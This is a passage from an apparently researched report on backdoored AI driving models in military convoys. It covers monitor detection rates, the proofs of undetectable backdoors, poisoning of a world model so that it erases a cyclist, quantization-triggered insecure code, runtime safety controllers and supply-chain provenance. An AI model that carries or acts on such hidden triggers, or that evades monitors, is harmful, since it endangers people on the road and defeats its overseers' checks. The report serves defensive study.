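| DropVLA | A word and a red dot make the gripper open | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 model decisions | 26%, with no false alarms |

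Most monitors had difficulty detecting the GoBA attack because each of the arm's movements looked normal and only the goal was wrong. TrustVLA, which caught every BadVLA attack, detected 18 percent of GoBA attacks and raised false alarms in half of the normal runs. Another monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on GoBA but detected only 4 percent of attacks at its chosen alarm threshold. A monitor can therefore have a high ROC-AUC and still miss nearly all attacks at the threshold it uses. On a real arm, TMT caught every GoBA attack without a false alarm, but the test covered only two tasks, with 30 runs each. A general-purpose anomaly detector did equally well in that test.

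These results come from a comparison made after the fact, and they depend on information that a convoy might not have. TMT selects which pair of layers to watch most closely only after it has flagged and confirmed a suspicious run on a familiar task. Without that part of the monitor, it detected just 15 percent of DropVLA attacks on new tasks. If an enemy saved a trigger for one important day, TMT would have no earlier incident to use.

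False alarms would also be more disruptive in a convoy than in a bench test. If each of ten trucks had an independent 8.6 percent chance of a false alarm per trip, about 59 percent of trips would include at least one. At 0.57 percent per truck, about 6 percent would. Delay also matters, because if a truck's model made two decisions a second, 5.7 decisions would take almost three seconds. At 15 metres a second, the truck would travel about 43 metres in that time.

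### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who controls a model's training can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. Let f again be a clean model and g a tampered one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

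|Pr[D(g) = "tampered"] − Pr[D(f) = "tampered"]| ≤ ε,

where ε is so small that it can be ignored. Any test would then flag clean and tampered models almost equally often.

One version of the theorem covers any classifier, but only when the inspector can run the model but not look inside it. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The tampered model treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An inspector who found a single input on which the two models differed would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking also depends on.

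In another version, the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces its random starting numbers with numbers that contain a secret pattern. To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. This proof covers a fairly simple kind of model called random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, using a different assumption.

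The theorem does not show that any particular truck has a backdoor, or that the backdoors in the robot-arm studies are undetectable. Those backdoors came from poisoned examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggest that data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction. The proof for an inspector with full access also does not cover the deep networks used in VLAs.

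It also assumes that the attacker can make precise changes to the model's input. A signature has to arrive intact, which is feasible in a data file but would be much harder with a painted board seen through a dirty camera on a moving truck. The theorem still rules out a general certificate, so no inspector can honestly promise that a model that passes a scan has no hidden trigger, whatever the attacker did.

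### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this works when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns.

The simplest example is a task whose correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input. The defender picks a random r and calculates g(x + r) − g(r), where g is the model's output, instead of giving the model the suspicious input x. If the model is right about both inputs, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). The attacker may have prepared x but could not have predicted r, so neither input is likely to contain the trigger. The defender can repeat this with other random values of r and compare the results.

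Recognising a person on a road isn't a linear function of pixel brightness, and adding a random image to a street scene would only make the model's output less reliable. The proof shows that a hidden trigger can sometimes be removed even when it can't be detected, but it doesn't provide a way to remove one from a truck's model.

More practical methods offer weaker guarantees. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Enough noise to hide a sign might also keep the vehicle from detecting a pedestrian. Further training may weaken a backdoor, although Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive it. Reese and colleagues describe work on language models in which training meant to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

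*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tries to remove unknown backdoors from language models using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. The TMT researchers also retrained their tampered robot models, which raised the success rate on normal tasks with the trigger present from at most 0.4 percent to between 92 and 96 percent. But the retraining used paired scenes with and without the trigger, so the defender had to know the trigger already. TrojAI concluded that complete removal remains unsolved.

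### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A buyer who can't be sure that a model is clean can still limit what it can make the truck do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues for this approach in software agents. A hidden instruction may do nothing if the model has no authority to act on it, and even a clean model can cause serious damage if it has too much authority. The paper therefore recommends independent controls on what a system can do, which it considers more reliable than scanning alone. It does not test vehicles, but the same principle applies to them.

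In a truck, such a control would be a small, separate program between the model and the steering, throttle and brakes. It would pass on the model's movement commands only if they met fixed rules. Engineers can read and test every line of such a program. It should run on its own computer, so that a fault or an intruder in the autonomy stack can't switch it off.

A speed rule could require the truck to be able to stop within the distance that it can see is clear. If the clear distance is d, the reaction time τ and the braking rate a, the speed v must satisfy

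vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a truck with 30 metres of clear road could travel at up to 49 kilometres an hour and still stop in time. With 10 metres, it could travel at up to 26 kilometres an hour. The controller would enforce this limit even if the model commanded full throttle.

The clear distance has to come from a sensor that the model can't influence, such as a radar whose signals go straight to the controller. If the controller relied on the model's list of obstacles, a trigger that made the model miss a person would make the controller miss that person too.

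An area rule keeps the truck within a permitted corridor. At 5 metres a second, the truck in this example needs about 5.6 metres to stop. If its position estimate could be off by three metres, the controller must start braking almost nine metres from the edge. The rule relies on that estimate, so a spoofed satellite signal could take the truck out of the corridor without the controller reacting.

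Limits on braking need more care, because a truck sometimes has to brake hard. The controller could allow gentle braking whenever the model commands it and hard braking only when the radar confirms an obstacle. In the earlier example of two trucks 30 metres apart, a follower that reacted after 1.6 seconds stopped with almost no gap left. If the controller in the lead truck limited unconfirmed braking to 2 metres per second squared, the gap would never fall below about 25 metres. However, the truck would respond more slowly to a real obstacle that the radar misses. The controller also has to brake by itself when the radar detects something that the model does not respond to.

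Some actions could require a person's approval, such as leaving the planned route, crossing an unchecked bridge or driving on after an unexplained stop. The person needs to see the camera image and not only the model's description of it, because a tampered model could describe a blocked road as clear. The list of these actions has to be short, because if each of ten trucks sent six requests an hour, the supervisor would get one every minute and might soon approve them without looking.

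The following table applies these limits to a supply convoy.

| What a tampered model might do | What the controller could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate towards soldiers at the depot | Enforce the speed limit and brake for obstacles on radar | Radar may miss someone lying in tall grass |
| Leave the route and head for enemy lines | Stop the truck inside the corridor | The cargo is stranded in the open |
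| Take the wrong fork within the permitted area | Nothing, unless that turn needs approval | Delay or an ambush |
| Brake for an obstacle that isn't there | Soften the braking and alert a supervisor | The truck still blocks the road |
| Drive into a crater on the route | Stop if a separate sensor measures the ground | The truck is damaged or stuck |
| Stay still when ordered to move | Alert a supervisor | The delivery fails |

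The controller is much better at preventing movement than at ensuring it, so it is more useful against a crash or a runaway truck than against an enemy who only wants to keep the supplies from arriving. A simple backup program could help by following the truck ahead at walking pace, using radar and no learned model. It could get a column out of an ambush if the truck in front was still moving. Otherwise, someone would have to drive the stranded truck remotely or climb aboard.

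### DARPA's plan to attack real vehicles

Whether a backdoor causes harm depends on the whole vehicle, so testing has to cover all of it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, notes that researchers have mostly tried attacks on AI under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield. It concludes that the security risks of military AI in actual operations "remain largely unknown".

DARPA's response is a programme called SABER. Bastian (2025) presented it to potential contractors that March in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The programme aims to build a model "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Its targets are autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, according to the notice copied by GovernmentContracts.us. In the formal request for proposals, *HR001125S0009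 SABER*, DARPA asks for tools and a method that the military could use in operational testing, which judges whether equipment works under realistic conditions.

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine different attacks to cause real harm on the battlefield. DARPA told potential bidders that one group of contractors would provide details of the ground and air vehicles when the programme began and as it planned each exercise. Other groups would together form the red team.

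These documents describe SABER's aims and organisation but contain no test results. Unlike ordinary trials, a red team exercise could measure how often inspectors find a hidden trigger and how often the controller prevents harm when they don't. The red team could plant a trigger in a copy of a truck's model, then give the truck to inspectors who don't know what the trigger is.

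## What changes when many vehicles use the same model?

When a hundred vehicles run the same model, they all share its flaws, so a sign or dust cloud that stops one will probably stop the others. This is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail at once because they share a defect or dependency. An enemy needs only one trigger or blind spot to attack the whole fleet.

### Where vehicles share parts

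Foundation models can spread a fault furthest, because competing companies may start from the same model. Kodiak AI, a California company, makes driving software for freight trucks and military vehicles. Kodiak states in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that all its training data comes from vehicles running its own software. But it also uses publicly available vision-language encoders, which are learned components that connect images with text. A rival could build on the same encoders and inherit the same faults.

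Vehicles from different manufacturers can also share a supplier's whole autonomy stack. Overland AI's stack, OverDrive, runs on General Dynamics' robotic mule and Textron's Ripsaw M5, as noted earlier. ASDNews (2026) reports that the company has also fitted OverDrive to a prototype of ROGUE-Fires, the Marines' uncrewed missile carrier. Overland AI (2025) advertises a kit of sensors and computers for putting OverDrive on "any ground vehicle". None of these announcements proves that the vehicles run the same model.

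There is stronger evidence that Kodiak's freight and military vehicles share software. Its first military prototype, a Ford F-150 pickup, ran the same software as its long-haul trucks, according to SAE International's *Q&A* (2024). The company has since put its system on a tracked Textron vehicle. In early 2026 the Marine Corps hired Kodiak to automate ROGUE-Fires, a missile carrier, and Kodiak AI announced that it would use its "existing software stack". An enemy could therefore start looking for weaknesses in the missile carrier by studying a Kodiak freight truck on a public road in Texas.

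The Marines have not committed ROGUE-Fires to one supplier. In January 2025, Forterra won a contract to automate the same vehicle, according to Breaking Defense's *Kodiak AI lands Marine Corps deal to add driverless tech* (2026), so three companies have worked on it. This lets the Marines compare three self-driving systems, but the vehicles in service will use different systems only if the Marines buy more than one system.

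Vehicles with different models may still depend on the same service. Ukraine's Starlink outages, described earlier, affected very different machines at once because they all used the same satellite link. Kodiak's licence fee covers software and route updates, remote monitoring and remote assistance, and its driverless trucks communicate with one operations centre over Verizon's mobile network. A missile carrier on a Pacific island would presumably need different arrangements from these commercial ones. Kodiak does not rely on the detailed maps that many self-driving companies use, so an error in such a map would be less likely to mislead all its trucks.

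Vehicles with completely different software can also use the same chip. Kodiak plans to run its next system on two Nvidia Drive AGX Thor computers, according to S&P Global's *Kodiak AI partners with Nvidia to enhance autonomous driving technology*. A second computer helps if the first burns out, but not if both have the same design flaw. Such a flaw is more likely to crash or slow the software than to make a model mistake a ditch for a road.

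### How a fault passes from one model to the next

A company can train its own part of a driving system on clean data and still inherit a backdoor from a model it builds on. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) demonstrated this in *BadDreamer* with a world model, which predicts how the scene ahead of a car will change over the next few moments. A second model, the planner, uses the world model's internal representation of the scene to choose the car's path.

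The researchers used VaViM, a published world model, and its companion planner, VaVAM. They fine-tuned VaViM on eight-frame clips from a car's front camera, training it to predict the last four frames from the first four. In the poisoned clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so VaViM learned to predict that this particular rider would vanish. The attacker in this scenario can add clips to the world model's training data but cannot alter the planner, which learned only from clean driving data.

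The researchers then showed both models scenes with the yellow rider in all four opening frames. They counted how often the world model erased the rider from its prediction, how often the planner drove on when it should have slowed or stopped, and how often both happened in the same scene.

| Training data of the world model | Rider erased | Planner drove on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
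| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

At the higher level of poisoning, both errors occurred in 64.8 percent of scenes when the rider could be missing from some of the opening frames, compared with 5.7 percent for the clean model. On ordinary footage, the system built on the poisoned model predicted paths slightly closer to the real ones than the clean system did.

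The backdoor sometimes responded to objects other than its intended trigger. A rider in blue produced both errors in 24.6 percent of scenes, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 percent. The paper gives no figures for the clean model on these two objects, but thorough tests with ordinary cyclists might have revealed a problem.

The title calls the attack transferable because the fault passes from the world model to a clean planner. Shuai and colleagues did not test whether the fault also passes to another company's planner, or whether it survives if that company trains the world model further. In the robot-arm study by An and colleagues described earlier, further training weakened a backdoor but did not remove it.

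The experiment used one pair of models, one camera and one kind of trigger. It measured planned paths on recorded video, not actual driving, so no collision could occur. Radar might have detected the rider regardless of what the world model predicted. The size of the test is unclear because an appendix lists only 28 triggered test clips at the higher level of poisoning, but the reported percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 28.

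### Ten trucks and one shared fault

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of shared faults with the beta-factor model. It divides each unit's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike all the units together, and the rest comes from causes that strike each unit separately:

shared part = βp, separate part = (1 − β)p.

Suppose ten trucks each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a mission, and the mission fails if three or more of them do. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published measured values for driverless convoys. If all failures are independent, β is zero and the chance of losing three or more trucks is

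1 − (0.99¹⁰ + 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ + 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸) ≈ 0.000114,

or about 1.1 in 10,000 missions. The three terms in brackets are the chances that no truck fails, that one does and that two do.

Now suppose a tenth of the risk is shared, so β is 0.1. All ten trucks then fail together with probability 0.001, and each truck also has a 0.9 percent chance of failing by itself. The chance of losing three or more is

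0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000083 ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1.1 in 1,000 missions. That is nearly ten times as high, although no truck has become less reliable. Even if only a hundredth of the risk were shared, the chance would almost double, to 2.1 in 10,000.

The difference would be hard to see in ordinary performance records. The average loss is about one truck per ten missions in both cases. The share of missions with no failures even rises slightly, from 90.4 to 91.3 percent, because some failures now happen on the same day.

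For some convoys, those trouble-free missions matter most. On a narrow track with no room to pass, one stranded truck stops everything behind it. If that makes the mission a failure, the convoy does slightly better when failures are shared. Shared failures make it do much worse if the trucks can pass one another and the troops need eight loads out of ten.

The beta-factor model has two weaknesses here. In the model, a shared cause affects every truck, but a misleading sign affects only the trucks that pass it. Shared causes also occur at random in the model, but an enemy who knows a trigger can choose when to use it.

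### The argument against monoculture

Farmers who plant a single crop variety risk losing the whole harvest to one disease. Computer security specialists have long compared networks of identical machines to such crops, and economists now use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argued that this monoculture can do harm even without an attack or other shock.

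Kleinberg and Raghavan considered two firms that each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and the second hires its top-ranked remaining candidate. They proved that, under two conditions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two hires together are worse than if both firms had used their own recruiters.

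The reason is that a fresh opinion can be worth more than a second choice. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a ranking whose errors have already affected the first hire. If the firms rank the candidates separately, the second firm gets the top remaining candidate from a new ranking, with new errors. In symbols, if π and σ are two separate rankings of equal accuracy, the first condition is

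E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

Here π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates that π ranks first and second. One condition is that when the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

The theorem applies to few convoy decisions, because trucks on the same road don't compete for anything. The closest case may be when an officer sends two robots to the same position by different tracks, so that one mine can't stop both. If one model ranks the tracks, the second robot takes the track ranked second. A different model would rank the remaining tracks independently, and its top choice could be better than the first model's second choice, even if the different model were slightly less accurate.

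*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare even there. For convoys, the older comparison with crop disease is the better argument against monoculture, because an army's enemy is looking for weaknesses that its vehicles share.

### Different models with the same mistakes

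A buyer who uses two models gains protection only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 language models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

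In the larger set, models from the same company agreed about seven percentage points more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An army that buys the two best models available may therefore get less diversity than it expects. Models from different companies can also make nearly the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

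Copies of one model add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.679 between the errors of two copies of the same language model. With N forecasters and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten copies, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy, although the market's figure has a margin of error of about five points.

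These figures depend on what researchers count as independence. Two models may agree on a wrong answer because they learned from the same data, or because the question is badly worded and would mislead anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline or a different set of models and questions.

All these results come from language models, so they don't provide a value of β for trucks. Ten trucks running the same model see slightly different images of the same crater, which could make their errors less alike than those of ten copies answering the same question. Earlier research, summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A supplier might therefore be able to find driving models that fail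 in different places, instead of choosing only by average score.

### The argument for sharing

Shared software gets more testing. By the rule used earlier for test drives, splitting the same number of failure-free runs evenly between two models doubles the upper limit on each one's failure rate. Experience with one kind of vehicle can also improve the software in another. Kodiak's off-road tests improved how its freight system handles dust, rocks and other small obstacles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

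A shared model can be faster to repair, because engineers who find a fault have only one model to correct and retest. If the fleet used two models, however, trucks running the unaffected one could keep delivering during the repair.

A single design is also cheaper. In *Overland AI Is the First Ground Autonomy Company*, Boots, Bonk and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of each vehicle to fall significantly as production grows. They founded Overland AI and would benefit from larger orders, but spreading development costs over more vehicles would lower the cost per vehicle for any manufacturer.

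Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. The best-known evidence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

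The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. Ganssle quotes the researchers as rejecting the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

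Supporters of using several program versions criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent shared failures. Driving models from different companies may also share failures. For example, cratered forest is hard to interpret, and if two companies both lack pictures of it, their models will probably both do badly there.

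The experiment still suggests that diversity has some value. Even in the cases where eight versions failed, the other 19 gave the right answer. If all eight gave the same wrong answer, a randomly chosen version would be wrong in those cases about 30 percent of the time, and a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions about 20 percent. That improvement is far smaller than a buyer who assumed the versions failed independently would expect.

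### What diversity costs

An army can vary the models, the sensors or the controllers that take over when something fails.

| What differs | Main protection | Main cost | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving models | A flaw or trigger in one model affects fewer trucks | A second round of integration, testing and support | Foundation model, training gaps, difficult terrain |
| Sensors | Dust or an attack that blinds one type leaves the others | More equipment, calibration and false alarms | The model that interprets all the sensors |
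| Fallback controller | A simple program can stop a truck whose model misbehaves | An extra computer and some unnecessary stops | The controller's own design |

Using different models is usually the most expensive of the three options. Knight and Leveson describe paired programs in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. When the Airbus programs disagree, the system disconnects and the crew can still land safely. When the railway programs disagree, the signals turn red. Comparing two programs can reveal a disagreement but not which program is right, and a truck under fire may have no safe default like a red signal. A majority vote requires a third model, and all three have to run on the truck.

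Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), though language models have made each version much cheaper. If the same language model writes every version, it may make the same mistake in each.

An army can also give different trucks different models, so that each truck runs only one. According to Breaking Defense, the Marines spent $30 million putting Forterra's software on ROGUE-Fires. This gives a rough idea of the cost of adding a supplier, but not of supporting a second software stack for years.

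Using a second supplier makes it less likely that an enemy can stop every truck in a convoy, but more likely that it can stop some of them. Suppose each supplier's model has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that an enemy can exploit. If all ten trucks in a convoy use the same model, the chance that the enemy can stop all of them is 1 percent. If two suppliers provide five trucks each and their flaws are independent, the chance of losing at least five trucks is about 2 percent, but the chance of losing all ten is only 1 in 10,000. The average loss is the same. On a narrow track, though, five stopped trucks could block the other five, so it may be better to use one model per convoy and send the convoys by different roads.

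Adding different types of sensor costs less than adding a second stack. Kodiak's trucks carry cameras, radar and LiDAR with overlapping views, but the company's perception software processes the data from all three. If that software misinterprets the scene, extra sensors may not help unless one of them also sends data directly to a separate controller. The designers would also have to decide what the truck does when the sensors give conflicting readings, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

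A separate fallback controller probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it can be small and use no learned model. Kodiak's trucks have one, a custom computer that controls the steering, throttle and brakes independently of the main autonomy system. According to Kodiak AI, the truck checks more than 1,000 safety-critical processes and components ten times a second, and pulls over or comes to a controlled stop if one of them fails.

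Such checks are designed to catch broken parts. A model with a backdoor might run on working hardware, respond on time and report a clear road with high confidence, so a fallback controller that only checks for failed components would not take over. The controller would also need the independent limits on speed and area described earlier. An army could reasonably put the same controller in every truck, because engineers can test a small program far more thoroughly than a driving model. But a fault that made the controller stop one truck needlessly could also stop all the others.

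## Where do the models, data and sensors come from, and can a buyer check?

A buyer who wants to know where a vehicle's AI model came from can start with its model card, where the publisher describes how it built and trained the model. The army contract announcements described earlier don't name any base models, so the clearest example is civilian. The American chip company NVIDIA publishes driving models that anyone can download, and some of them contain weights that originated in China.

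### An American driving model with Chinese ancestors

NVIDIA makes a family of vision-language models called Cosmos-Reason for robots and vehicles. The model card for the first generation, *Cosmos-Reason1*, lists its base as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA trained it further on videos of robots, people and traffic. The cards for the second generation, *Cosmos-Reason2-8B* and *Cosmos-Reason2-32B* (2026), list newer Qwen models as the bases.

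NVIDIA then built a driving model on the second generation. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), it takes camera images and navigation instructions and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. The model card lists Cosmos-Reason2 as the base but doesn't mention Qwen, so a reader has to open a second card to learn that the model builds on Chinese weights.

To find the original base weights of the next driving model, released in August 2026, a buyer has to read a technical report as well as two model cards. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) names Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner as the model's base. The card for Cosmos 3 Super, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), gives that model's basis only as "Cosmos Framework" and mentions Qwen models only as tools for making training images and captions. The technical report, also titled *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026), says that training started from Qwen3-VL-32B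 for the Super version and from Qwen3-VL-8B for the smaller Nano version. The card for the Nano version, NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, names no base weights.

NVIDIA's training changed these models considerably. In the company's own tests, Cosmos 3 Super scored 79.3 on driving questions and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 40.7, though their scores on general questions were almost the same (73.7 and 72.8). These scores don't show whether a backdoor in the original weights would survive the extra training. In the robot-arm studies described earlier, further training weakened backdoors without removing them. None of NVIDIA's documents reports a backdoor in Qwen.

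The smallest version, Cosmos 3 Edge, started from NVIDIA's own models. It is the version NVIDIA recommends for its Jetson computers, which fit inside a robot or vehicle. A larger model can still influence a smaller one through distillation, which trains the small model to reproduce the large one's outputs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development* reports that NVIDIA designed Alpamayo 2 Super as a "teacher" for models that run inside the car. A distilled model could pick up some of Qwen's behavior without containing any of Qwen's weights.

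None of these cards mentions a military vehicle. NVIDIA intends some of the distilled models for the Drive AGX Thor computer, which Kodiak plans to use, but this is not evidence that Kodiak uses Alpamayo.

### What someone could alter on the way to the truck

| Step | What someone could alter | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The finished file, or the training behind it | The publisher's hash would expose a swapped file, but only its training logs might expose tampered training |
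| Training data | Individual clips, or the choice of clips | A list of datasets with the supplier's name and a hash for every file |
| Labelling | The answers that the model learns | The person or program behind each label, and the results of repeat checks |
| Fine-tuning | The added data, the settings or the resulting weights | Training logs, the code version and saved intermediate copies |
| Conversion for the onboard chip | The rounding of the weights, or the whole file | The tool, its version and its settings, so that the buyer can repeat the conversion |
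| Sensors | Chips or built-in software | A parts list and a hash of the software read from a delivered unit |

Labelling is easy to overlook because programs now do much of it. According to the Cosmos-Reason1 card, people and programs together labelled nearly every dataset. The card states that NVIDIA labelled the driving data, but doesn't name who labelled the other datasets or which programs were used. The Cosmos 3 card lists 1,115 million captions written by Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model. The data for the generating half of Cosmos 3 contains exactly that many images and videos, so Qwen3-VL seems to have captioned all of them. A reviewer who only watched the videos would not detect errors in the captions.

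Driving data has the same weakness. *Alpamayo-R1*, the paper on an earlier model in the series, describes written explanations of driving decisions that came partly from automatic labelling and partly from human review. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super can also produce structured labels, so errors in its labels could carry over into models trained on them.

Converting a model produces a file that differs from the one on the original model card. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10.5 billion weights, which would take 21 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The latest version in NVIDIA's catalogue stores weights in eight bits, and the compressed download is 9.94 gigabytes. Rounding the weights saves memory but loses some accuracy. In a simplified example, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.125, the nearest value the eight-bit format can hold. Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos Reason2 8B*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's onboard computers,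 also uses an eight-bit copy. The computer compiles more code the first time it runs the model.

The rounding can trigger an attack hidden in the model. In 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich built language models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code after rounding. A buyer should therefore test the rounded version, because the original may pass tests that the rounded version fails.

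Conversion is the easiest of the six steps for a buyer to check. *Cosmos-Reason2-2B FP8*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by a user called cagataydev, lists the source model, its Qwen ancestry, the conversion tool and version, and which part of the model the tool rounded. With the same calibration examples, another engineer could repeat the conversion and compare the results. Most buyers could not repeat a model's training. One stage of Cosmos 3 Nano's training, for example, used 1,024 of NVIDIA's data-centre chips and 31 trillion tokens.

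### Does China hold 90 percent of the robot data market?

Citing Scale AI's internal estimates, Fenkell told the March 2026 hearing that China "owns roughly 90%" of the commercially available robotics data industry and produces the data for 60 percent less than American companies can. He also described seven Chinese data-labelling hubs and warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day solely to produce training data.

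Scale AI sells training data and would gain from the federal measures that Fenkell requested. His written statement doesn't explain how the company calculated "90%", which could refer to revenue, hours of recordings or the number of datasets. The percentage might be very different for each.

Depending on the unit, an analyst could accurately report very different shares of NVIDIA's robot data as coming from AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai. The Cosmos 3 technical report lists about 5,360 hours of robot recordings, of which 4,370 came from AgiBot. That is 82 percent of the hours, but AgiBot accounts for 46 percent of the recorded episodes and less than 1 percent of the listed tasks. The task counts are hard to compare because each dataset defines a task differently.

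This is one company's choice of data for one model, so it cannot confirm or refute an estimate of the whole market. It does make plausible Fenkell's broader point that American developers rely on Chinese robot data. But robot recordings made up only 8.7 percent of the hours in Cosmos 3's movement data, and AgiBot's recordings made up about 7 percent of the total hours.

The 90 percent figure also covers only data for sale, so it leaves out driving data that companies record for their own use. Kodiak says it uses only data it recorded itself, and the 10,000 hours of driving in Cosmos 3's movement data came from NVIDIA's own logs. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to where a driverless truck's data comes from. It is more relevant to a robot that picks up and stacks the cargo.

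### Chinese LiDAR

The Shanghai company Hesai is the largest supplier of automotive LiDAR, with about a third of the market's revenue in 2024, according to the research firm Yole Group. A buyer who avoids Chinese AI models may still get a commercial vehicle with a Hesai sensor.

A truck's LiDAR could build a detailed 3D map of a base the truck visits every day. Robbins raised this kind of risk at the House hearing. Hesai says its sensors can't store the data or transmit it wirelessly, and that the data goes only to the customer's computer. The Department of Defense lists Hesai as a Chinese military company, a label Hesai has challenged in court.

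A buyer can test Hesai's answer. An engineer can open a unit to look for a radio or unexplained memory, and can record everything that passes through its cable. A sensor that measures a million points a second, at eight bytes a point, produces about 29 gigabytes an hour, and a vehicle's owner would probably notice an upload that large. A rough outline of the buildings would be far smaller and easier to hide, but the sensor would need the vehicle's computer to send it, so that computer deserves at least as much attention.

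A LiDAR that can't send data off the vehicle could still report false measurements. Altered software inside it could delete the points that represent an obstacle, and the autonomy stack would then receive data showing an empty road. Radar or a LiDAR from another maker could expose the error, but only if the vehicle's software compares the sensors' readings. A buyer who inspects one unit also learns little about the next shipment.

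### What a hash, a signature and a bill of materials prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight in a model file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number. If the buyer's hash matches the publisher's, the buyer has the same file that the publisher hashed.

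A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but the file could already have been unsafe by then. If an attacker poisoned the training data in March and the publisher calculated the hash in June, every later copy of the poisoned model will match. A hash also gives little protection if it is on the same web page as the file, because an intruder who can replace one can probably replace both.

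A digital signature on the hash solves that second problem, as long as the buyer gets the publisher's public key from somewhere other than the download page. A valid signature proves that someone with the publisher's secret key approved exactly this file. That person could be a dishonest employee, a thief, or an honest engineer who didn't know the data was poisoned.

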